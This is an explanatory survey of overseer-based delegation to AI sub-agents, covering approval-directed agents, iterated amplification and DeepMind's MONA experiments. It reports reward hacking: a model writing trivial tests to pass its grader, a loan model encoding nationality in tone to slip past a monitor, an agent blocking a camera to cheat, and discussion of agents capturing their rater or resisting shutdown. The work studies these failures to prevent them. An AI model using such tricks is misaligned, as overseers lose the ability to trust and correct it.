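# Overseer-Based Delegation to AI Sub-Agents: Feasibility and Competitiveness

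## Why put an overseer between people and AI workers?

Overseer-based delegation is an approach to building advanced AI safely. An overseer, usually a person with AI helpers, assigns tasks to other AI systems, called sub-agents, and trains them using its judgements of their work. The sub-agents may be more capable than the person overseeing them, but the hope is that a weaker judge whom people trust can still direct them. The idea arose because developers can train a system on a task only if they have a way to evaluate its performance, and they lack one for much of the work people would most like to delegate.

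### Where the training signal comes from

A machine-learning system improves by adjusting itself towards whatever scores well. Engineers call the source of the score the training signal, and it takes three common forms. A label is the correct answer for an example, such as the word "cat" for a photograph of a cat. A demonstration is a person's performance of the task, which the system learns to copy. A reward is a number the system receives after it acts. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible.

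OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) asks where the training signal for machine learning comes from, a question that technical work usually skips. Sometimes a short program can supply the signal, by counting the score in a game of Go or checking that a list of numbers is in order. Otherwise, people have to label, demonstrate or judge. They can judge some behaviour that they can't demonstrate well, such as a simulated robot body doing a backflip, an example from Tallinn and Ngo's *Automating Supervision of AI Delegates*. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect such judgements as ratings, train a second model to predict them, and use its predictions as rewards.

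For some tasks, none of these methods works. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) calls such tasks "beyond human scale" and gives as examples setting economic policy, managing the security of a large computer network, and designing a city's transit system. The transit example shows how each kind of signal fails.

Labels would have to be past designs paired with judgments of how well they worked, but a transit system's results arrive about ten years after the decision. Demonstrations are available, since planners draw up networks all the time, but a system that copies them will plan about as well as they do, and their choices may be far from the best possible. The remaining option is ratings. An official can read a plan and decide whether it sounds sensible, but that doesn't show whether it would serve the city better than a rival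 plan over thirty years. Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF, makes a similar point about city layout in *Directions and desiderata for AI alignment*. He writes that human ratings can train a system to human level, but that going beyond that seems to require spending billions of dollars to try out its ideas.

### What goes wrong with a stand-in

Developers in this position usually choose something they can measure. For buses, the obvious measure is ridership. Human Transit's *Basics*, a planner's introduction to transit, imagines a town with 18 buses. To carry the most passengers, the town should run all 18 along its busiest streets, where waits will then be short, and leave some districts with no service. It could instead spread the same buses, at the same cost, so that everyone lives near a stop, but every route would then be infrequent and few people would ride. According to *Basics*,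 there is no technical answer to how the town should divide its buses between these two aims, because that depends on what the town values. An AI system trained to maximise boardings would make that political choice without having been asked to.

Deutsche Bahn, the German railway, leaves cancelled trains out of its punctuality figures, which rewards managers for cancelling late ones. *Der Spiegel* alleged that managers had approved the cancellation of long-distance trains to improve the figures. The company denies embellishing its data and told NPR that the report relied on chat messages between dispatchers (*Germany's train service is one of Europe's worst*, 2025). The incentive to cancel late trains is an example of Goodhart's Law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

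When AI agents are trained on an imperfect stand-in for the real goal, more capable ones can do worse on the goal itself. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) describes a traffic simulation in which one AI-controlled car had to merge onto a busy highway. The goal was a short average commute, but the agents were rewarded for high average speed. Smaller models let the car merge, which slowed the traffic a little. Larger models stopped the car on the ramp so that the many cars already on the highway didn't have to brake. This raised the average speed but lengthened the average commute, because the stopped car went nowhere. The paper covers nine stand-ins across four simulated environments. Five led to a fall in the real reward, and in four of those the fall came suddenly as the models grew, with little warning. In an Atari game where the stand-in rewarded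 a plane for surviving without shooting, however, larger models generally did better on the real score too.

Average speed was a perfectly reasonable thing to measure, and Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, make that part of their definition of the problem. They begin with a base policy, meaning some ordinary way of behaving, such as a standard model of how people drive. Write *R* for the real reward and *P* for the stand-in. *P* counts as a proxy for *R* if the two have a correlation *r* > 0 over the situations and actions that arise under the base policy. Now let *J*(π, *R*) be the average real reward that a policy π collects over time. Reward hacking occurs when training on *P* produces a policy π with

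*J*(π, *R*) < *J*(π_base, *R*),

that is, a policy worse by the real standard than the ordinary behaviour the designers started from. With human-like drivers, higher speeds do go with shorter commutes. The correlation fails once an optimiser finds behaviour that such drivers never show.

The definition also suggests a remedy, which is to penalise the agent for straying too far from the base policy. Laidlaw and his co-authors prove that this penalty sets a lower bound on the improvement in real reward, and it helped in every environment they tested. But the weaker the correlation, the heavier the penalty has to be. The penalty also discourages unfamiliar behaviour, which is what a city is asking for when it wants a better plan than any planner has drawn.

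Human approval is also a stand-in. Christiano and colleagues warn that an agent that maximises users' reported satisfaction may keep up false appearances or manipulate the users. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports that Christiano and the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton called RLHF a "temporary band-aid" at a public lecture in November 2026, because it rewards a system for getting a high score and not for helping anyone. The worry is no longer confined to simulations, since developers have documented reward hacking in recent frontier models, as Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*. Penalising the cheating with an automated monitor can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses.

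### Delegation and supervision

If no fixed measure works, one alternative is a judge who understands the aim and can revise the score as new ways to game it appear. Whether this is practical depends on who does the work and who checks it, which are easily confused. Tallinn and Ngo call the first delegation and the second supervision. A city that lets an AI system redraw its bus map has delegated the work, but it supervises the system only if someone monitors and evaluates what the system does, and continues to after it enters service.

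Tallinn and Ngo want something between a tool and a fully autonomous system, which they call an aligned delegate. People use a tool through a fixed interface for a set range of jobs, which is too rigid for work like running a company. A fully autonomous system pursues its own goals for as long as it runs, whether or not anyone has asked it to. An aligned delegate acts flexibly on request but tries to do only what its principal intends, within the scope of its assigned tasks. For example, a delegate assigned to plan bus routes would not start lobbying the council for a bigger transport budget, even if that would help. Tallinn and Ngo accept the loss of such uninvited help because ruling it out sets a clear limit short of full autonomy.

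Supervision looks like the harder of the two halves. Expert chess and Go players already have trouble telling an AI's blunders from its brilliant moves, and a transit plan has far more consequences than a chess move. Tallinn and Ngo therefore expect people to need AI for supervision too. The AI may be a tool the supervisor uses, like the model that predicts human ratings in RLHF. It may also be a delegate that supervises another delegate, in which case somebody has to supervise it as well.

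In overseer-based designs, the overseer assigns a task, sub-agents carry it out, and the overseer's evaluation of the result is used to train them. Christiano and colleagues sketch how this might work for a choice between two transit designs. The overseer asks how useful each design is, what it costs and what could go wrong, then splits each question into smaller ones. Usefulness depends on which groups of riders gain or lose, how many people will travel and how often the trains will be late. Cost includes construction, upkeep, disruption to the streets and how to weigh spending now against spending later. Sub-agents answer the small questions, and the overseer combines the answers.

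The person makes the value judgements at that last step, including the choice between short waits for many people and some service for everyone. There is no outside measure of a good answer, and the aim shows only in how the person combines the pieces, so the person is needed. The researchers' own method, iterated amplification, trains a model to reproduce the answers of such a team and then uses that model as the helper in the next round.

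### Aligned, corrigible, competitive

An AI system is aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. This definition, which Tallinn and Ngo take from Christiano, concerns motive and not skill, so a planning system that tries to follow its instructions but misreads them and puts a depot in the wrong suburb is still aligned. A system can be aligned with its developer but not with the customer who uses it, so in a chain of delegation it matters whose wishes each sub-agent is following.

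A system is corrigible if it keeps its overseers informed and accepts correction and shutdown. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, adds that it might also help with corrections and safeguards. Corrigibility is valuable when the overseer is imperfect because it lets people repair mistakes they didn't catch in time.

Training can fail to produce an aligned system in two ways. Outer alignment fails when developers would dislike the result of a system pursuing what they reward. The traffic agent failed this way, because it did what the speed score rewarded. Inner alignment fails when the system learns a goal different from the one developers reward, which can happen even when the rewarded goal is sound. Tallinn and Ngo imagine an agent that learns to follow instructions in a virtual world full of traps. Falling into a trap usually ruins the task, so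 the agent learns to avoid them. It might avoid them only to complete the task, or because it has come to value its own survival, and both versions earn nearly the same reward. Developers could tell them apart by sometimes ordering the agent into a trap and rewarding it for going. But this works only for side-goals that someone has anticipated, and broad training will involve many unanticipated ones.

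A useful proposal has to be competitive as well as safe, since doing nothing is, as Hubinger observes, quite safe but no help. He divides competitiveness into two parts. Training competitiveness is whether a team with a reasonable lead could build the system this way without losing that lead. Performance competitiveness is whether the finished system would do the jobs people want advanced AI to do. An AI transit planner that was extremely expensive to train would fail the first test, and one that could answer questions about a timetable but not create one would fail the second.

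### Three requirements

Christiano sets a higher bar. In *Directions and desiderata for AI alignment* he asks that a solution be secure, competitive and scalable.

A secure system holds up even when an adversary controls its surroundings. He doesn't expect it to perform well under those conditions. He asks only that it never respond to a bad input by actively trying to hurt people, so long as they keep physical control of the hardware and the training. A scalable method keeps working as the underlying learning gets much more powerful. A fixed and slightly wrong reward function fails this test, as the merging car shows.

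A safe system is competitive if it costs little more than the best system anyone could build by any means. Ideally, the share of resources spent on alignment should fall towards zero as AI grows more capable, a much stricter standard than Hubinger's affordable lead. Christiano's main reason for this standard is rivalry. If one developer alone adopts an expensive safe method, the most efficient systems will come from whoever accepts the largest risk of catastrophe. Regulation could limit this within a country, though with difficulty. Limiting it between countries would take an international agreement, since a cautious country could fall behind a reckless one. Christiano thinks society will accept some extra cost for reliable alignment, but the higher the cost, the harder it is to reach the necessary agreement. In late 2026, he described a related pressure to Patel (2026) in *Paul Christiano*: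 a developer that holds back a powerful system for safety may have it stolen, because security at the leading laboratories is too weak.

Christiano grants that it may be impossible to meet all three demands, but he sees no fundamental obstacle yet. If there is one, he argues, people should learn exactly what it is while they still have time to prepare. That is a good argument for aiming high in research, but it gives less guidance to a developer who has to decide this year whether a partial solution is good enough to use.

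### What has to be true

Overseer-based delegation depends on five assumptions, and each of them is open to doubt.

1. The work can be split. The transit example divides neatly on paper, but Christiano and his co-authors ran their experiments on toy puzzles, with a program in place of the human who does the dividing.
2. The overseer can judge the work. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that AI systems doing safety research may offer arguments that people cannot evaluate. A team that spent much of 2025 on "hard fuzzy tasks", where success is difficult to pin down, made little progress, according to *Alignment is not solved*.
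3. The whole stays aligned. Sub-agents that each mean well may still add up to a system that does something nobody wanted. Copies of one model also share weights and training data, so one copy's blind spot may be every copy's.
4. Oversight reaches agents stronger than the overseer. Hinton, in Field's report, compared the task to having a five-year-old supervise a very tough adult. Christiano expects better grading to help for the next few generations of models, but he gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.
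5. The cost is bearable. Each check uses time and computing power that a less careful competitor can put into the work itself.

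## How does an agent guided by an overseer's approval work?

The simplest overseer-based design has one overseer and one agent. Christiano set it out in 2014 in *Approval directed agents*, an essay on the website Arbital. He calls the overseer Hugh and the agent Arthur. Each time Arthur has to act, he estimates how Hugh would rate every available action after thinking about it at length, and then takes the action with the highest expected rating. In symbols, Arthur picks the action *a* that maximises

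E[*A*(*s*, *a*)],

where *s* is the current situation, *A*(*s*, *a*) is the rating between 0 and 1 that Hugh would give after, say, a few hours' thought, and E is an average over Arthur's uncertainty about what Hugh would say. An agent with a long-run goal picks the action that maximises

E[*r*₀ + *r*₁ + *r*₂ + …],

where *r*₀ is the reward for the present step and the other terms are the rewards for all the steps that follow. Arthur's formula has no later terms. The future affects his choice only through Hugh's opinion of where an action is likely to lead.

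Suppose Hugh runs a taxi firm and tells an agent to "paint all the cars pink", an example instruction from a discussion on Arbital. If the agent's goal is to maximise the number of pink cars, it has a reason to spray the customers' cars in the yard too. It also has a reason to keep Hugh from switching it off if he changes his mind halfway through, because fewer cars would end up pink. Hugh would have to think of every such problem in advance and write the goal to prevent it.

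Arthur treats the instruction as evidence about which individual actions Hugh would approve of. Suppose he expects a rating of 0.3 for spraying the nearest car, 0.6 for ordering paint for the whole fleet, and 0.9 for asking whether Hugh means the customers' cars too. He asks, gets an answer, and then considers a new set of options. When Hugh rates an action, he cares about getting the cars painted, but also about the price of the paint and the customers' feelings. If Hugh cancels the job, stopping becomes the action he would rate highest.

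Hugh's ratings should reflect how bad each mistake would be. Christiano imagines Arthur deciding whether to drive over a bridge. Arthur thinks it has a 1% chance of collapsing, and he believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will. If Hugh always rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and turning back has 0.01, so Arthur crosses. If Hugh instead rates needless caution 0.995 and crossing a bridge that collapses 0, turning back has a slightly higher expected rating than crossing.

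Arthur acts only on ideas that look good to both him and Hugh, so the weaker judge limits his decisions. At chess he would play the moves Hugh thinks are good, which may not be the best. Christiano gives several reasons why Arthur could still do better than Hugh. Hugh's deliberation is mostly hypothetical, because Arthur predicts the ratings without waiting for them. The imagined Hugh can therefore have assistants, powerful computers and hours to consider a choice that Arthur makes in an instant. Hugh can also judge much smaller decisions, such as which lines of play a chess program should explore. Billions of small choices, each well judged, could add up to far better chess than Hugh's.

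### Why approval might be safer than a goal

Christiano argues that mistakes tend to be mild when an agent is guided by approval. An agent given a slightly wrong goal may work against its developers and hide this from them, since being discovered would hinder the goal. By contrast, if the overseer, Hugh, is apathetic and rates actions after only a glance, the approval-guided agent, Arthur, becomes a lazy worker, and somebody will probably notice.

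Arthur also doesn't need a detailed understanding of human values to avoid the worst errors. Christiano groups him with other "act-based" agents, which serve a user's short-term preferences about what to do next. Christiano writes in an essay on Arbital that such agents need "only the vaguest understanding of humans" to see that users don't want to be killed. *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, adds that people's strong disapproval of manipulation is easy to learn, even though their values are hard to learn in detail.

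Arthur has less reason than a goal-directed agent to resist correction. An agent with a fixed goal will usually do worse at achieving it if someone edits the agent. Arthur will accept changes to his own reasoning, and even a different overseer, if Hugh would approve of them, and he will search for flaws in his own design if Hugh would want him to. This makes it important to specify the right overseer. Christiano admits that if developers accidentally specified some other intelligent overseer, it might approve of whatever looked reasonable to Hugh to keep its influence. He thinks this is unlikely because a botched description of Hugh will probably not describe anyone in particular.

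The argument that failures would be mild works best when Hugh is careless or Arthur is ignorant. It is weaker when Hugh gives high ratings to actions he misunderstands, since an agent that pursued ratings for their own sake would look for those actions. Christiano proposes applying the approval rule to Arthur's internal decisions as well. When Arthur decides what to compute to predict Hugh, he should run a calculation because Hugh would approve of running it. Such an agent wouldn't search for errors in Hugh's judgement to exploit, because Hugh wouldn't approve of that search.

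Christiano said the most important question for follow-up work is probably whether anyone can build an agent like that. He pointed out that agents selected for winning approval in tests won't necessarily seek it elsewhere. Similarly, evolution selected people for reproduction, but they don't reliably try to have as many children as possible.

### How the overseer grows with the agent

Approval works best when the overseer is very able. In Arbital's *Approval-directed bootstrapping*, Christiano suggests starting with a weak agent that thinks for a long time. It can oversee a slightly more able agent, which can then oversee one more able still. Developers don't need to build a chain of separate systems, because the overseer can ask the agent for help when rating its proposals.

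Suppose Arthur proposes sending the taxis to a cheaper garage. Hugh doesn't know whether the garage's paint will last, so he asks Arthur to look into it. Arthur's answer is also an action, so Hugh would have to approve of it too, and he may consult Arthur again on a smaller point while judging it. In practice, Hugh rates only a random sample of proposals, and developers use those ratings to train a model that predicts how he would rate the rest. Arthur is little help at first, but as the ratings accumulate, Hugh comes to judge better with Arthur's help than alone. Arthur then learns from better ratings and becomes a better helper. Iterated amplification builds a similar loop into the training procedure.

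Christiano expects this process to lead to good judgement if the early overseers approve of stronger successors and can recognise a real improvement. This condition is hard to meet because Hugh is judging the same system that advises him.

### Could the agent capture its rater?

Arthur might be able to earn high ratings by deceiving Hugh, drugging him or taking over the terminal where he enters them. Christiano blocks the simplest version of this by defining an action's rating as what Hugh would say if someone asked him about the action instead of carrying it out. Hugh would therefore rate a plan to brainwash him without having been brainwashed, and he would reject it.

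Byrnes (2026), in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, compares approval-direction to human pride. Alex admires Hugh, who prizes honesty. Alex could trick Hugh into thinking him honest and would enjoy the praise, but the Hugh in his imagination is appalled by the plan as soon as Alex thinks of it. Byrnes doubts that iterated amplification will ever produce very powerful AI, and he wants to preserve approval-direction without it. He describes two problems he can't yet solve. A real person can't inspect the billions or trillions of plans an advanced AI would consider, so a learned imitation of Hugh has to do it, and the imitation may diverge from the real Hugh. The imitation also can't judge a plan that relies on physics Hugh has never heard of.

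Learning from examples creates a further difficulty. If Arthur predicts whatever ratings end up in the records, a captured Hugh can enter ratings too. Suppose Arthur can either do nothing or capture Hugh. A free Hugh would rate these actions 0.9 and 0.1, and a captured Hugh would rate them 0 and 1. An agent that simply maximises its next reward compares the 0.9 it gets for leaving Hugh alone with the 1 it gets after capturing him, and it captures him. Arthur compares the two actions as judged by the same rater, whoever that turns out to be. If he thinks Hugh will end up captured with probability *p*, doing nothing has an expected rating of

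0.9(1 − *p*),

and capturing Hugh has an expected rating of

0.1(1 − *p*) + *p*.

Arthur chooses capture only if *p* is greater than 4/9. He will leave Hugh alone if he expects to, and will capture Hugh if he is fairly sure that he will.

When a critic challenged him on this, Christiano conceded that the expectation could be self-fulfilling. An outsider who hoped to seize control of the ratings later could exploit the same weakness by, in effect, promising to reward Arthur for helping. Christiano replied that developers can make each action too small to contain a whole plan for taking control. Hugh would then see the plan unfold and could give its early steps low ratings. The critic worried that a single action is hard to define, since one command could start a network attack that cuts Hugh off immediately and takes months to complete the takeover.

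### An experimental version: MONA

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested a trainable version of the idea at Google DeepMind, and they credit Christiano's essay with a similar aim. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The optimisation is myopic, or short-sighted, because training counts only the reward for the current step. The overseer supplies the foresight by rating how useful the step is likely to prove later. Training favours the action that maximises

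*r*_now(*s*, *a*) + *r*_approval(*s*, *a*),

where *r*_now is the immediate reward from the task. Ordinary reinforcement learning has the sum of all later rewards in place of the approval term.

MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which several steps together earn an undeserved reward that none of them could earn alone. For example, an agent might disable a sensor on Monday and collect the reward on Tuesday. In ordinary reinforcement learning, Tuesday's reward would reinforce Monday's sabotage, but in MONA it does not. The overseer does not need to work out what the sabotage was for, as long as disabling a sensor looks odd and gets less approval than honest work.

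MONA differs from Christiano's Arthur in that its training reinforces whatever the rater actually scored highly, so the agent can still gain by fooling the rater about the present step. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to influence its current state and current ratings, but none to influence later states or rewards.

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, giving both methods the same rewards at each step. In the first, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another copy of the model graded the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. After about 500 steps of ordinary training, the model answered a sorting problem by writing the same test ten times, using a list that was already sorted. Its program returned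 the list unchanged and passed every test. Programs from ordinary training did badly on tests that the researchers had held back. Across ten runs of each method, the MONA-trained model earned less reward in training but did much better on the held-back tests.

It isn't obvious why MONA helped here, since an easy test is still a correct one. Filan (2025) asked Lindner, a co-author of the MONA paper, about this in *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*. Lindner thought the grading model probably had a mild preference for thorough tests, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. He considered this a fair imitation of a human rater, who would find ten identical tests strange. MONA's success in this setting was therefore probably due partly to the grading model's preference, as well as to the short horizon.

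In the second setting, a loan decision, the model summarised an application, and a monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. The model then accepted or rejected the loan based on the summary alone. The researchers rigged the data so that the "right" answer matched the applicant's nationality every time and their cash flow 70% of the time. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, the best possible average without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. MONA reached about 0.4. Ordinary reinforcement learning scored higher, which required using nationality, but the monitor caught almost nothing.

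The model had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries instead of stating it. One applicant earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When she was Welsh, the summary praised her "very low debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers changed only her nationality to English, it warned of "very little disposable income". In one run the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still hid it, so the penalty for mentioning it can't have been the only cause. They suspect the model already tended to avoid the subject before this training.

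The third setting was a 4×4 grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earned a point for each box it pushed into the hole, and a camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. The designers wanted one box in the hole, but an agent could block the camera with a box and then push both in. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates from the data the DeepMind team released.

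| Training method | Blocked the camera and cheated | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% |

Farquhar and colleagues also began one experiment with an agent that cheated every time, and training it with MONA stopped the cheating. This suggests that MONA removes the incentive to cheat, rather than only keeping agents from discovering how. Letting the agent optimise over more steps generally made it more capable but also more likely to cheat.

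### Where the approval comes from

These results depend on how the overseer arrives at the rating. In another version of the loan experiment, the researchers replaced the overseer's opinion with a trial run. A frozen copy of the model read each summary and made a decision, and the reward for that decision became the approval. The agent again learned to cheat, writing summaries whose tone nudged the frozen copy towards the answer that matched the applicant's nationality.

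Farquhar and colleagues therefore rank ways of producing approval by how much each relies on outcomes. The safest is for overseers to ask whether a step would help them finish the job themselves, but that restricts the agent to plans the overseers could carry out. The researchers usually prefer that overseers ask a looser question: how useful does the step look if the agent carries on from there? The least safe is for overseers to wait for the outcome and rate it, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

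A very good forecast can be as risky as a trial run. If the overseer consults a prediction market about the loans, traders may notice the hidden signal and correctly predict a high reward, and the overseer will approve without knowing why the reward is high. Filan also raised a related objection that the AI researcher Richard Ngo had made in 2020. An overseer who reads the first paragraph of an AI-written book may approve because they like the finished work they imagine, without realising that it will be propaganda for AI. Filan concluded that the danger comes from an overseer who foresees the high reward but not the bad means of getting it. An overseer who doesn't foresee the reward won't encourage the scheme, and one who sees exactly how it comes about will reject it.

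Lindner agreed that an agent could in principle succeed this way under MONA. He thought training was unlikely to find such a strategy, because each small step towards it would have to be approved on its own. This is a judgement about what training tends to find, and the paper does not guarantee it. A short-sighted agent can still learn the first half of a reward hack by chance if that half looks good.

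### What MONA gives up

MONA doesn't address reward hacking within a single step. In the programming task, a model can write code that recognises each test and prints the expected answer, and in conversation it can flatter the user. Farquhar and colleagues argue that people can detect and fix such tricks more easily than schemes spread over many steps. So the length of a step matters, as it did in Christiano's reply to his critic. Lindner told Filan that developers should choose the longest step in which the model can't cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that the developers can't undo. Nobody knows how short that step would have to be for a very capable system.

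The other drawback is losing good ideas that the overseer can't appreciate. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in a game where top players at first took its move 37 for a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues think that MONA would struggle to learn such a move. Filan, who follows computer Go, was less sure, since Lee and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it. Lindner suggested that a team of experts with time to debate the move might have approved it.

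A MONA agent can still surpass its overseer. Suppose the approval for a step equals the reward an expert would collect by taking over after that step. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a perfectly trained MONA agent then does at least as well as the expert, because it always takes the best next step given what the expert would do afterwards. Lindner similarly noted that he often recognises a student's research proposal as excellent when he wouldn't have thought of it himself.

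In January 2025 the researchers advised against using MONA on existing systems, because developers could still notice and patch most reward hacks. They recommended it for future systems whose reward hacks people can't detect, and perhaps sooner where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable. Lindner said he most wanted a follow-up test in a realistic setting, which the team had attempted without success.

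Heath's follow-up used the same grid with a less perfect overseer. The original approval scores came from a policy that already did the task correctly. Heath replaced them with scores from simple classifiers trained on examples to tell intended behaviour from cheating. In the best run the agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so longer training might have produced either competence or cheating. An agent that rarely finishes the task has few chances to cheat, and Heath acknowledges that the classifiers may have been too weak to teach it anything.

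## How can a weaker overseer train a stronger agent?

In 2016 Christiano turned bootstrapping into a training procedure called ALBA. In bootstrapping, an overseer gets help from the agent it is training. ALBA alternates two steps.

Iterated amplification alternates between two steps, which Christiano later called distillation and amplification. In distillation, developers use ratings from a slow but trusted overseer to train a fast agent. The agent will probably be slightly worse than the overseer at the task, but developers can run many copies of it. In amplification, several copies work for longer, each on part of a problem. As a team they are slow again but more capable than any one copy, and the team becomes the overseer for the next round.

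The method makes progress only if amplification adds more ability than distillation loses. Suppose ability could be measured on a single scale, and Hugh, the overseer, has 100 points. Distillation loses 10 points, so the first agent he trains has 90. Hugh and several copies of that agent reach 115 together. If the next round of distillation also loses 10 points, the second agent has 105, more than Hugh alone.

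Another option, called weak-to-strong supervision, is to train a strong model directly on a weaker model's labels and hope that it becomes more accurate than those labels. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) lists this approach alongside iterated amplification as a way to produce training signals. Iterated amplification tries to improve the labels.

### A personal assistant

*Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Ajeya Cotra's summary of Christiano's scheme, uses the example of a personal assistant. Rewarding an AI assistant for its client's eventual satisfaction might produce excellent new ways of working, but satisfaction is only a stand-in for the client's interests. Training the AI to copy a human assistant is safer but limits it to roughly that person's ability. Iterated amplification is an attempt to reach high ability using only the safer kind of training.

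Hugh first trains a model, *A*₀, to do the job as he would, including reading emails and arranging meetings. *A*₀ has no skills that Hugh lacks, but it's faster and can run in many copies. When a client wants her week organised, Hugh asks one copy to find a time for a recurring team meeting, another to choose lunch and a third to balance her budget. He then combines the results, and can spend his own time on problems such as a lunch that exceeds the budget. Developers train a second model, *A*₁, to reproduce quickly what Hugh and his helpers decided together. In the next round Hugh works with copies of *A*₁, so his helpers improve from round to round while his own abilities stay the same.

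The example assumes that *A*₀ is nearly as good as a person from the start. A commenter called this misleading and noted that Christiano had said he would probably correct it. The method can start from a much weaker agent, and in the version tested in 2018 the first model gave random answers.

According to *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, neither amplification nor distillation may introduce aims that the overseer doesn't share, which is a large assumption. The method also needs some people to have enough general ability that, with unlimited time and memory and assistants as clever as themselves, they could solve any problem that any intelligence could solve. Replying to a post by Vika (2018), *New safety research agenda*, Christiano said that amplification and distillation each look easier than the whole problem of training aligned AI, but that he expected almost all of the difficulty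 to turn up in at least one of them.

### The ideal version: a tree of people

Suppose Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as he would if he had the machine to help him. Asking it a question is like consulting a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, and so on. Christiano named this HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH", in January 2016. He considered it the best way he knew to specify what a person would conclude with enough help, though he said it had plenty of problems. One is that every copy might pass the question on, so that nobody answers it. Christiano accepted that HCH has no single definite answer in such cases. Limiting the number of levels avoids this.

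Even a limited tree is enormous. If each person may ask five subquestions, and there are six levels below the person at the top, the tree contains

1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 + 15,625 = 19,531 people.

At fifteen minutes each, they would spend about 4,900 hours on one question, or roughly two and a half years of full-time work for one person. If everyone on a level worked at the same time, the answer would be ready in 105 minutes. One more level would bring the total to 97,656 people.

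Distillation replaces the tree with a single model, trained one level at a time. People first answer the simplest questions on their own, and the model learns to copy their answers. Then one person answers a slightly harder question by asking the model five subquestions, and the model learns to copy that answer too. A single call to the model then stands in for six people. After the next round it stands in for 31, and after seven rounds in total it stands in for all 19,531.

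Each training example takes a person only fifteen minutes, however many levels the model replaces. If every round needed 1,000 examples (a made-up figure), people would spend 1,750 hours on the entire training. That is just over a third of the time the human tree would spend on one question, and the finished model could answer any number of similar questions.

The saving depends on the model finding shortcuts, because it can't do 4,900 hours of thinking in one quick pass. Some tasks have no adequate shortcut. For example, an unlimited tree could play perfect chess by giving every possible line of play to a different copy of Hugh, and no trained model could match that. Christiano and colleagues expect the model to learn methods quite unlike the tree's, perhaps treating a problem as a whole. They welcome this because solving the pieces separately can be much less efficient.

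### The algorithm

Christiano and colleagues (2018) turned the idea into a working algorithm. They write *H* for the human and *X* for the agent in training. Amplifyᴴ(*X*) is the team of *H* and several copies of *X*. To answer a question, *H* asks *X* a fixed number of subquestions, reading each answer before asking the next, and then writes the final answer.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this kind of reasoning with the question of how many pineapples are in Denmark. *H* could ask *X* for the population, how many pineapples the average Dane eats in a year, and how long a pineapple stays in storage. If *X* replied with 6 million people, two pineapples and one week, *H* would calculate 6,000,000 × 2 ÷ 52, or about 230,000.

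Training *X* takes a great many answers, and asking a person for all of them would be slow. Christiano and his co-authors therefore train a second model, *H*′, to imitate what *H* does when splitting a question and combining the answers. *H*′ should need far fewer examples than *X*, because it doesn't have to learn the whole task. Four processes run at the same time:

1. *H* answers a sample of questions with *X*'s help. The system records each question *Q*, the subquestions and their answers, and the final answer *A*, as a transcript (*Q*, *Q*₁, *A*₁, …, *Q*ₖ, *A*ₖ, *A*).
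2. *H*′ learns from these transcripts to predict *H*'s subquestions and final answers.
3. *H*′ takes *H*'s place in the team, and Amplifyᴴ′(*X*) answers many more questions. The system keeps only each question and its final answer.
4. *X* learns to give those final answers directly, without asking any subquestions.

At first, *X*'s answers are useless to *H*. But *H* can answer the easiest questions alone, and *X* learns to copy those answers. *H* can then use *X*'s help with easy questions to answer slightly harder ones, which *X* learns next. At each point, *H* with *X*'s help is a little better than *X* alone, so *X* still has better answers to learn from as it improves. *H*′ has to keep learning too, because *H* responds differently as *X*'s answers get better.

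The team doesn't have to be efficient. If ten copies of *X* together do only 10% better than one copy, *X* can still learn from them. The copies can work one after another, which helps with tasks that people would find hard to split up and do in parallel. They also have no careers or office politics to interfere with their cooperation. As *X* improves, *H* can also ask it to suggest useful subquestions.

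*H* doesn't have to read everything. If the question is about the largest risks in a hundred-page design document, *H* can ask about parts of the document and read short passages when necessary, while *X* processes the whole text. In the experiments, *X* processed each body of facts once and then answered many questions about it, which made training about ten times faster.

### Training without an outside score

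DeepMind's AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), learned through a similar cycle. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes a neural network that takes a position, gives each possible move a probability and predicts the result of the game. Before moving, the program uses the network to guide a search through many possible continuations, which produces better move probabilities. The network then learns to give those probabilities directly, which makes the next search stronger. The search is a form of amplification, and the training is a form of distillation. In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a world-champion program, after four hours of training.

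Apart from a term that keeps the network's weights small, AlphaZero's training minimises

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π(*a*) log *p*(*a*).

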